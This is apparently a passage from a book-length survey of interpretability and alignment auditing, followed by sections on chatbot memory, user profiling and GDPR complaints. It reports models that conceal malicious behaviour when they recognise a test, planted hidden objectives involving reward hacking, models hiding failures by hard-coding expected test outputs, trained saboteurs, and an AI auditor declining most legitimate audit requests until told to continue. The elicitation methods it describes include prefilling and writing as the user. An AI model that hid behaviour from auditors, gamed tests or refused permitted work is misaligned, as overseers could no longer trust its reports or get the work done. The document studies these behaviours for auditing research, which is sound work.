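These results extend the main finding of the Dallas case to newer models, using a different technique and many more prompts. They don't retest the finding about explanations of addition, since the lens shows that Opus reached 21 but not how it added 4 and 17 or how it would describe doing so. The work covers Claude models up to Opus 4.6 and comes from Anthropic, which also produced the attribution graphs, though the company invited outside comments. One of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), came from two neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory of consciousness behind the paper's comparison with the brain. They had several exchanges with one of the researchers while the paper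 was being revised, and some of the changes responded to their questions. Other teams can examine readings for some open models directly on Neuronpedia.

The lens is much quicker to read than an attribution graph because its output is a list of words. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed the directions for those words, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. An auditor who read only the model's original answers would have judged it safer than it was.

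Suppressing the strongest directions in the lens also made Sonnet 4.5 worse at mathematical problems when it had to answer directly, but much less so when it could write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replaced some of what the model would otherwise have held internally. This is a reason to think that the model sometimes uses what it writes in a chain of thought to reach its answer, even though other parts of the text may be invented.

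As with a probe, though, a word can appear in the lens without the model using it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens both times but affected only the first answer.

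The lens also misses information that the model uses. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with line breaks at about the right width, which requires some measure of line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines.

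The directions in the lens account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Each direction stands for a single token, so the lens can easily miss a concept that takes several tokens to write. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

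## Models with planted secrets: testing whether audit tools find them

Swapping Texas for California confirmed one step in one of Claude's answers, but it didn't show what else the researchers had missed. Nobody has a complete list of what Claude stores, so researchers can't check whether an audit has found everything. With a rule-based assistant, an engineer can delete a rule on purpose and see whether the checker reports the gap. Similarly, researchers train a fact or a habit into a language model, train the model to deny it, and count how often an auditor who hasn't been told what it is can find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

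### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind, an auditing game, in March 2025. One team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to uncover it. The objective involved reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training is scored to get high scores. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the builders also used adversarial training to conceal the objective, so asking the model about it directly wasn't enough. Three of the four teams found it.

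The game tested tools that read activations, such as sparse autoencoders, alongside simpler approaches. One was semantic search, which looks through the training data for passages similar in meaning to a query. Marks later wrote on the forum LessWrong that semantic search was a good baseline in the game. He concluded mainly that it is easier than he had expected to understand training data without looking inside a model. Few outside auditors could use this approach on a commercial assistant, because its training data is usually secret.

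The game also introduced a new way to question a chat model, which is to have it write the user's next message instead of its usual reply as the assistant. Marks and colleagues suspected that training a model to keep a secret mainly affects what it writes as the assistant, so it might reveal the secret when writing as the user.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. People can't play again once they know the answer, and few others have the skills. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an attempt to solve this problem with agents, language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. An investigator agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won the game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings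 raised the success rate to 42%.

Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to these wins. But the agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a person equally. The researchers had also used the game while developing the agent, which may have inflated its score. Another of their agents looked for worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations with each model. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

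### A word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared techniques on three kinds of secret:

- **A secret word:** the model gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from examples of hints.
- **An encoded instruction:** the prompt contains an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text. The model follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but won't reveal it.
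- **The user's gender:** the model answers questions about health or lifestyle as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man), but denies having any information about the user's gender.

The team first checked that training had worked. For example, the secret-word model should consistently choose its secret word when asked to give hints about any word it liked. All three kinds of model did far better on such tasks than the original models, and about as well as an original model with the secret written into its prompt.

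The auditor was another language model, smaller than the one under audit, to imitate the problem of checking a system more capable than its checker. It knew what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or gender, and five at the instruction. For the hardest test, the researchers asked the models outright for their secrets. A refusal contains no clue, so the auditor needed extra information from one of these techniques:

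| Technique | How it works | Result when the model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Start the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue | Over 90% for the instruction and gender, low for the word |
| Writing as the user | Let the model complete a user's message that guesses the secret | Over 90% for the instruction and gender, low for the word |
| Many examples | Show the model conversations in which an assistant gives secrets away | Largely ineffective |
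| Added noise | Disturb the activations at random and read the replies | Slight improvement at most |
| Logit lens or sparse autoencoder | Read words or features from the activations | Some improvement for the instruction and gender, but less than prefilling |

The logit lens is a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens that leaves out the averaged matrix J.

For the sparse autoencoder, the team had to choose which of the many active features to show the auditor. They scored each one like this:

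score = average activation × log(1 / share of tokens on which the feature is active)

A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on 1% of tokens scores 2 × log(100), or about 9.2 with natural logarithms. A feature with an average activation of 4 that is active on half of all tokens scores 4 × log(2), or about 2.8. The formula favours features unusual for this text over those active almost everywhere.

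Cywiński and colleagues think the internal methods did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret. If the word "gold" plays no part in producing "I can't tell you that", it may not show up in the activations. The methods helped more with ordinary questions, whose answers depend on the secret. As a control, the team took the same readings from the original models. These did not help the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

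Prefilling worked poorly for the secret word because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for it in another language noticeably improved the success rate. Similarly, the edit to "cheese" had left "fromage" unchanged.

Prefilling and writing as the user don't require access to activations, but an auditor can't do either in an ordinary chat window. An outside auditor needs the developer's permission or an interface that accepts a half-written message.

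### Questioning a model about another model's activations

Lists of words and features still leave an auditor with a lot to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it would examine. The auditor records activations from the suspect model, inserts them into the oracle's prompt at placeholder tokens, and asks something like "What is the secret word?" After an early layer, software adds each recorded activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

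h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two columns of numbers. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h makes v as long as h. This lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in size.

The oracle's training set had about a million examples. Some asked about instructions the model had received, others asked yes/no questions such as whether a film review was positive, and the rest asked for the words just before or after a piece of text. None involved a model with a planted secret. Even so, the oracle found the secret word in 21% of tests, against 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For the encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%.

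The oracles matched or beat the best method that lacked internal access on two of the three kinds of secret. The exception was presumably the encoded instruction, because prefilling had exceeded 90% on it.

An oracle's answer may be fluent but invented. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main problems, along with answers too vague to be wrong. An oracle can also reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from that, in which case it reveals no more than reading the prompt would.

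The team's changes to the training made answers more specific and reduced fabrication, but the team calls the capability gain marginal. A simple safeguard is to ask the same question several times. In one test, the oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. When the team kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. In 1,000 cases, the filter would leave 194 answers, about 183 of them correct, while the unfiltered method would give 466 correct answers and 534 wrong ones.

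Results also depend on how testers score the answers. One oracle almost always answered "No" when asked whether a model was being sycophantic, so its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. But in 83% of pairs of one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic case, it gave "Yes" a relatively higher score for the sycophantic case.

A result in which an oracle reports no secret is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect a gap in the oracle's training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between the information that activations contain and the information that an oracle can put into words, and describes blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles.

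### Fifty-six models in AuditBench

AuditBench tests tools on a wider range of secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 sample conversations that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model to resist confessing. In the milder method, the model imitated replies from which another model had removed the confession. In the stricter one, it also learned from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding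 them produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. A selection of the average success rates:

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
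| Writing as the user, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Each of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In raw text completion, the suspect model continues a piece of text with no chat format. The helper is a second model that writes many varied prompts and collects the replies. Without the helper, the agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs in which it was available.

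Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, those trained on documents with the milder protection. Under the stricter protection, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. For models trained on sample conversations with the stricter protection, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

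A tool can harm an audit by giving the agent false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. In other cases the evidence was good but the agent misread it. One model hid its failures on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code.

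Internal tools could still help. One behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when a user mentioned specific legislation. In one model with this behaviour, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But prefilling and text completion with a helper each succeeded in 15 runs.

These rates use a lenient standard, since a run can count as successful even if nine of its ten accusations are false. In a real audit, someone would have to check all ten. The agent was also fairly weak by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may depend less on a helper.

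### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. They trained probes on one set of requests, then tested them on a different set that disguised such intent in new ways. If the autoencoders' features corresponded to the concepts a model uses, a probe using only a few of them should have still worked well on the second set.

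An ordinary linear probe on the full activations was almost perfect, even on the new requests. A probe restricted to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of that gap. Even an unrestricted probe did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some relevant information.

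The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of several other disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match the autoencoders at tasks such as spotting low-quality datasets.

Marks argued that the harmful-intent result is weak evidence about the quality of the features, because even a perfect set might not produce a better detector than a standard probe. The comparison also differs from an audit, because an auditor searching for an unknown secret has no labelled examples to train a probe on. A sparse autoencoder can suggest something to look for. Smith and colleagues used theirs this way on their own data and noticed that the harmful and harmless requests had different formatting, such as brackets at the end. They removed these differences before the comparison,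 which may have helped the ordinary probes too.

### Women farmers over 65

Language models can also audit other kinds of network. In November 2026, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested them on small networks that predict whether a patient with bleeding around the brain will die within a month. All the patients were simulated, so the true relationships were known exactly. To some of the data, Liu and Yang added an artificial one, such as

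added risk = 0.9 × (laboratory value − 6), for values above 6

A value of 8 adds 1.8 to the log-odds of death, which multiplies the odds by about six. The laboratory value had no medical meaning, so the auditor couldn't guess the relationship from a textbook.

The main auditor was GPT-6 Astra. With the weights printed in its prompt and no tools, it recovered the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights. It became unreliable at 3,457 weights, finding one type of relationship in only one of three attempts. When it could run calculations on the network, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights.

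Astra did equally well in those tests whether it had access to the weights or could only enter made-up patients and read the predicted risks. These networks have at most 20 inputs, and their predictions change smoothly, so a program can try a good spread of possible patients. Nobody can cover the messages someone might send to a chat assistant that thoroughly.

Liu and Yang also planted a fault a real hospital might have. They made the records understate deaths among women farmers over 65, to imitate patients whose families take them home to die. The network trained on these records underestimated that group's risk by 1.6 in log-odds, so a patient with a true risk of 20% would appear to have a risk of about 5%. With the calculator, Astra identified the group, including its age limit, in all six attempts. It also raised one false alarm in six attempts on a network without the fault.

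A short program with no language model found the group in under a second, although it put the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang had designed its search knowing what kind of group they had planted, whereas Astra devised its own. A second program, which split the patients with a decision tree, missed the group. Correcting the fault does require the weights, and a script did this slightly better than Astra. The script raised the group's log-odds by 1.51 and changed other patients' by 0.13 on average, while Astra raised the group's by 1.48 to 1.49 and changed other patients' by at least 0.20.

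The instructions given to Astra also made a large difference. With a one-sentence instruction and no tools, it declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, usually because the task left some choice open. After Liu and Yang told it to make a reasonable choice and continue, it declined none of 24.

In networks with no planted relationship, Astra still listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per attempt. These were real but small irregularities in the networks, caused by training on a limited number of patients. Astra measured them correctly and described them as accurately as the planted relationships, so a doctor who ignored how small they were might mistake them for medical findings.

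Training several networks and keeping only the findings they share doesn't solve this. Liu and Yang trained three networks on different random samples of the same patients, and all three contained the same interaction between two laboratory values, even though the formula that generated the data had no such interaction. An auditor who wants to know about patients has to check such a finding against other data.

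### From planted secrets to ordinary knowledge

Planting a secret can leave traces that make it too easy to find. For an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. The models' activations were biased towards the secret whatever the topic, so methods that examine the models' internals looked unrealistically effective. The published version uses ten unrelated examples for every one that teaches the secret.

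Planting a secret can also damage a model, making an internal tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 published models that applied a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. On average, these models scored 85.7% as high as the original model on a conversation test. Some could no longer explain a decision because their training had rewarded a bare "yes" or "no". The researchers restored much of the lost ability by retraining the models on the same rules with pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The logit lens, an internal tool, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

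In another set of 19 models, the lens also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The 19 models share only three planted behaviours, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Mixing in ordinary conversations, the remedy that Cywiński and colleagues used, sometimes made the models worse at conversation.

Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest moving each trained model part of the way back towards the original:

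new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

If training changed a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, a q of 0.8 keeps 80% of that change, so the new value is 0.58. A lower q preserves more of the original model but weakens the planted behaviour. This method was used on models deliberately trained to have biases that a medical assistant might plausibly pick up from its data, such as choosing rheumatoid arthritis more often when the patient is a woman.

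Knowledge from ordinary training may be harder to find than a planted secret. Cywiński and colleagues planted each secret in a single round of training, and they expect that one acquired over several stages could be spread more widely through the network. Their auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for, which an auditor of a new assistant usually wouldn't. But ordinary knowledge could also be easier to find, since models aren't trained to hide most of it. A direct question may be enough to bring out many of these facts, though Gekhman and colleagues found some that a thousand attempts failed to bring out.

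A tool that misses planted secrets is a poor choice for a real audit, but finding them doesn't guarantee that a tool will work in one. In AuditBench, the success rate also depended on how the secret was planted. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the milder protection and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stricter protection. Nobody knows which of these two kinds of model, if either, resembles one whose problem arose without being planted.

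Anthropic has tested its own audits in a similar way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and correctly cleared two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behavior, so this was an easier test than AuditBench.

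Anthropic has also used auditing agents on models it was preparing to release, including the Claude 4 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents found behaviours that the company then described in its published reports. The audits have no known success rate, because nobody had a list of the behaviours to be found.

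## User profiles: what a chat assistant stores and infers about a person

Cywiński and colleagues trained models to adjust their answers to a user's gender while denying that they had any information about it. Ordinary chat assistants hold information about their users too, in three forms:

- **Saved memories** are short notes, such as "User is vegetarian", that the app keeps as text outside the network.
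- **Past chats** stay in the user's account. The app can search them or condense them into a summary.
- **Estimates in activations** form while the model processes a conversation. The wording of a question may suggest the user's age or income, for instance, and the model may adjust its answer to fit.

Software adds relevant notes and passages from old chats to the model's input along with the user's new message. A company could show a user exactly what text the model received, but it has no such text for the estimates about the user.

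### One user, three records

Ines, an invented user, is 68 and lives in Lyon. In March, she tells her assistant to remember that she is vegetarian, and it saves a note. In April, she asks which foods to avoid while taking warfarin. The assistant answers without saving a note, but the chat stays in her history. In May, she asks for a cheap way to visit her grandchildren in Hawaii. She doesn't give her age or income, but the assistant could guess at both from her message.

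| Information about Ines | Where it is | What she can see |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | Saved memory | The note, in the app's settings |
| Takes warfarin | The chat from April, and perhaps a summary | The chat, but not always whether a later answer drew on it |
| Older, with little money | Activations during the chat in May | Only the answer |

Ines could also ask the assistant what it knows about her, as OpenAI suggests for ChatGPT. But the reply is generated text, so she shouldn't treat it as a complete record. Claude, for example, gave a fluent but incorrect description of how it added 36 and 59.

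### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users control

The next table is based on a help page from each company: OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. The OpenAI and Anthropic pages are from the second half of 2026. Google's page is undated and seems to describe older settings, so the Gemini column may be out of date. Some controls depend on the user's plan or region.

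| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | A summary or a list of saved memories; "Sources" under some answers | A list of topics; links to past chats that an answer used | A list of saved information; a label under some answers |
| Correct | Edit the summary or a memory, or type a correction in a chat | Edit a topic, or type a correction in a chat | Edit an item |
| Delete | Delete memories, chats and files separately | Delete topics and chats separately | Delete an item |
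| Export | Not covered on this page | Data exports include all memories | Not covered on this page |

OpenAI acknowledges that the summary can leave out details, and that the list of sources under an answer may not include everything that influenced it. If warfarin appears in neither place, Ines can't conclude that it had no effect on the answer. Some users can switch back to ChatGPT's older memory feature, which keeps an explicit list of notes and is easier to audit than a summary that the software keeps rewriting.

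Anthropic claims that the settings page lists everything Claude remembers. "Everything" presumably means the saved topics, since past chats are separate and estimates about the user in the model's activations don't appear there. Google warns that Gemini sometimes displays the label "Your saved info" by mistake, so the label is weak evidence that a saved note affected a particular answer.

By default, Claude doesn't save notes on sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. Users can allow these notes, and Claude then displays a notice each time it saves one. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that some details, such as criminal history and immigration status, stay out of memory even then. Anthropic doesn't mention a similar limit on searches of past chats, so a search could presumably still find an old conversation about a medication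 such as warfarin.

### Removing an outdated fact

Suppose ChatGPT saved a note that Ines takes warfarin, and she stops taking it in June. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a fact to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and to remove the fact from the summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. Deleting the chat alone can leave the note in place. The "Don't mention this again" option only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

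Claude's older memory feature, which some business customers still have, summarised a user's chats every 24 hours, and deleting a chat also removed its content from the summary. With the newer feature, notes remain after the user deletes the chat they came from. A truth maintenance system would withdraw a statement that had lost its only support. With Claude, Ines has to remove such notes herself, although she can see them in the list of topics.

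Gemini can also draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and other services through a feature called Personal Intelligence, which Google was offering to paying subscribers in the US in early 2026. Google says the feature uses "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world", so it also processes information about people who may never have used Gemini. To delete something Gemini has learned from a connected app, the user has to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. If the user does only one of these, Gemini may find the information again in the remaining chats or the connected app. If the user deletes the original email, Gemini's answers may not reflect the deletion for days.

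### Two thousand memories from 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's saved memories with what users had written. Eighty people, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and donated the files. The files contained 2,050 memories, from 65 of the 80 people.

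The files linked each saved memory to the message that had triggered it, so an auditor with such a file can trace a memory to its source, much as a doctor could type HOW to see how MYCIN had reached a conclusion.

Users had asked ChatGPT to save 84 of the memories, or 4%, and it saved the rest on its own. The team identified requests by searching for terms such as "remember" and "add to memory". The example terms in the paper are all English, but 48 of the 80 donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. Even if it missed three out of four, users would have requested about 16% of the memories.

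OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not save sensitive information unless the user asked. The team had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, classify the memories. It found personal data in 28% of them and specially protected data under the GDPR, most often about health, in 7%. About 35% of participants had health information in their memories. The 28% figure is probably too low, because the GDPR counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, and most notes in a personal account are about its owner. GPT-4o also matched the human annotators' classifications only 74% of the time.

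About half of the memories (52%) described the user's state of mind, usually a wish or goal. One recorded a fear of failure, particularly in major career decisions.

To check whether memories reflected what users had said, the team first measured the overlap in wording:

overlap = tokens of the memory that appear in the user's text ÷ all tokens of the memory

Dash and colleagues found an average of 47% when they used only the message that triggered the memory, and 84% when they used the user's full history. They read too much into the second figure when they describe it as the share of memories directly grounded in users' words, because a long history contains most common words anyway. The history also included earlier memories, so a mistaken memory could count as support for a later one.

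Their other check is more informative. GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history, and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Earlier memories counted as evidence here too, but this probably made little difference, since the average rating was 4.25 out of 5 with the full history and 4.11 with only the user's messages from the same chat.

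One of the weakly supported memories was that a user liked Nirvana, which ChatGPT inferred from the user's request for similar bands. Some unsupported memories may have been correct, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access.

Someone who read only the list of memories would miss most of what a search of past chats could find. ChatGPT saved a memory after only 2,050 of the 22,971 messages in these conversations. In another 12,784 messages, GPT-4o found personal information that it could remove by rewording.

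The team also trained open models to reword questions so that they reveal less about the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The new version contains no statement about the user for a note-writing program to save, but the model answering it may still respond as if the user smokes cannabis.

### A dashboard for the model's estimates

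Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a display that shows users a chat model's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, and trained probes for these four attributes.

The probes needed conversations with users whose attributes the team knew. No suitable collection existed, so language models wrote 13,900 invented conversations. After the user's last message, the team added the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activations at its final token. Each probe gives the probability that the user belongs to one group, such as adolescents:

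p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here h is the column of activations and w holds the weights the probe learned. The probability is 50% when w·h is 0 and about 88% when it is 2.

The added words prompt a guess, so these "reading" probes might detect an estimate that the model wouldn't otherwise have formed. The team also trained "control" probes on the user's last message without the added words. These were almost as accurate, which suggests the information is also available in ordinary conversations.

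To change an estimate, the team added a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations in layers 20 to 29:

h′ = h + 8v

where v is the control probe's column of weights, scaled to a length of 1. They asked 30 questions per attribute, each under two opposite settings, such as adolescent and older adult. GPT-4 then had to match the two answers to the two settings. Guessing would succeed about half the time.

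| Attribute | Accuracy of reading probes | Accuracy of control probes | Correct matches, reading probes | Correct matches, control probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The model first suggested both direct and connecting flights for a trip to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. If an assistant formed the same estimate of Ines, she might get the same false answer and have no way to find out why. The researchers changed the activations deliberately and chose questions whose answers might depend on the attribute, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model's own estimates change its answers.

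### Trying the dashboard on 19 people

Nineteen people then used the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The dashboard showed the model's estimates next to the chat and let users fix an attribute at a value they chose.

After six messages, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the accuracy on invented conversations. Real people may reveal these traits less clearly than characters that a language model has written to fit a label. Averaged over all messages, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, but this gap is uncertain because there were only eight men and 11 women.

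One man had not mentioned his gender, but the dashboard showed "female" and the chatbot suggested dresses. Although the reading was wrong, it seemed to match what the model had inferred about him, which is what an auditor needs to know.

Participants also changed the settings to see how the answers would differ, and nearly half of them found biased responses. One asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day itinerary after setting his socioeconomic status to low. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Another participant, a woman, also found she got better answers as a man, and said it made her sad that these settings didn't match who she was.

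Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the estimates, and seven worried about privacy. On average, participants still strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.11 out of 7). Most participants were students or researchers, so other users might react differently.

Such a dashboard shows only the attributes for which someone has trained a probe. The activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues built a year later could in principle remove this limit, although their answers are sometimes made up. The help pages for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini describe saved text, chats and files, but don't mention showing users the estimates in a model's activations.

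### A refused phone contract

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives Ines some rights beyond what an app's settings offer. She can ask a company whether it processes data about her, get a copy, and have errors corrected. If a company makes a fully automated decision about her that has legal or similarly significant effects, she is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

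The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, found her credit insufficient. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had calculated her score, it told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

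An expert appointed by a court in Vienna listed the minimum she would need:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her address or date of birth
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. With all this, she could have recalculated her own score and seen whether a wrong address had lowered it.

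According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation of an automated credit assessment must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The headnote in Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as explaining the procedure and principles rather than disclosing the algorithm. If a trade secret is an obstacle, proceedings can take place in private.

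A list of flights is unlikely to count as a decision of this kind. But if a phone company let a language model reject customers without human review, it might have to explain those rejections. The expert's list would help little, because the "formula" would include billions of weights, and an explanation written by the model might not reflect how it reached the decision.

The GDPR defines profiling to include automated evaluation of a person's economic situation or health. The estimates that Chen and colleagues read from activations seem to resemble such evaluation, but a ruling about credit scores doesn't settle whether a user could demand to see the estimates.

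### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT.

noyb's first complaint, in April 2024, was that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was impossible (TRT World, *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'*). OpenAI said it could only block the date on certain prompts (Engadget, *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children*). noyb also complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed where the date came from.

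noyb's *Complaint* (2025) is about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. All of this was false, but the answer correctly gave the number and genders of his children and the name of his home town. noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to fine OpenAI and to order it to delete the output and fine-tune the model.

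Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over both cases. OpenAI has had a single EU establishment since 15 February 2024, so one national authority now leads on cross-border cases, according to the European Data Protection Board's report on ChatGPT (EDPB, 2024). The Schrems complaint reached an Irish complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and was still pending late that year, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that the Irish authority was still handling the Holmen complaint in October 2026.

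Jansen asks whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data at all, which could decide such cases. The article suggests that this depends on whether the statement appears to be fact or fiction. ChatGPT's answer about Holmen looked factual because it used his full name and included true details.

TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI gave it web search, but that noyb maintains the false information remains in the system. Search results can change an answer without changing any weights, so the network might produce the same story with search turned off. But the network may never have stored a statement that Holmen was a murderer. It may have made up the story when he asked, much as GPT-4.1 made up spouses for people in GPTKB.

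### Requests a company can and can't easily meet

If ChatGPT had saved the wrong birthday as a memory in Schrems's own account, OpenAI could have dealt with it quickly. For a statement that comes from the weights, every step is harder:

| Request | Saved memory | Statement produced from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Provide a copy | Print the note | Ask the model many questions and record the answers |
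| Name the source | Show the message that triggered it | Search the training data, without proof that any document caused the answer |
| Correct it | Edit the note | Edit or retrain the weights, or block the answer |
| Confirm the correction | Read the note again | Repeat the questions in many forms |

OpenAI could search its training data for Schrems's name to see whether any document contains the wrong date. If one does, removing it would not change a model already trained on it. If none does, the date is probably a guess, and OpenAI has no stored entry to correct.

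A company could instead train the model to decline questions about a person's birthday when it lacks a reliable source. That might have met Schrems's objection that ChatGPT kept guessing instead of reporting that it didn't have the date. It would not give him the complete copy of his data that he also requested, because a refusal doesn't reveal what the weights contain.

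## Assistants that keep their knowledge outside the network

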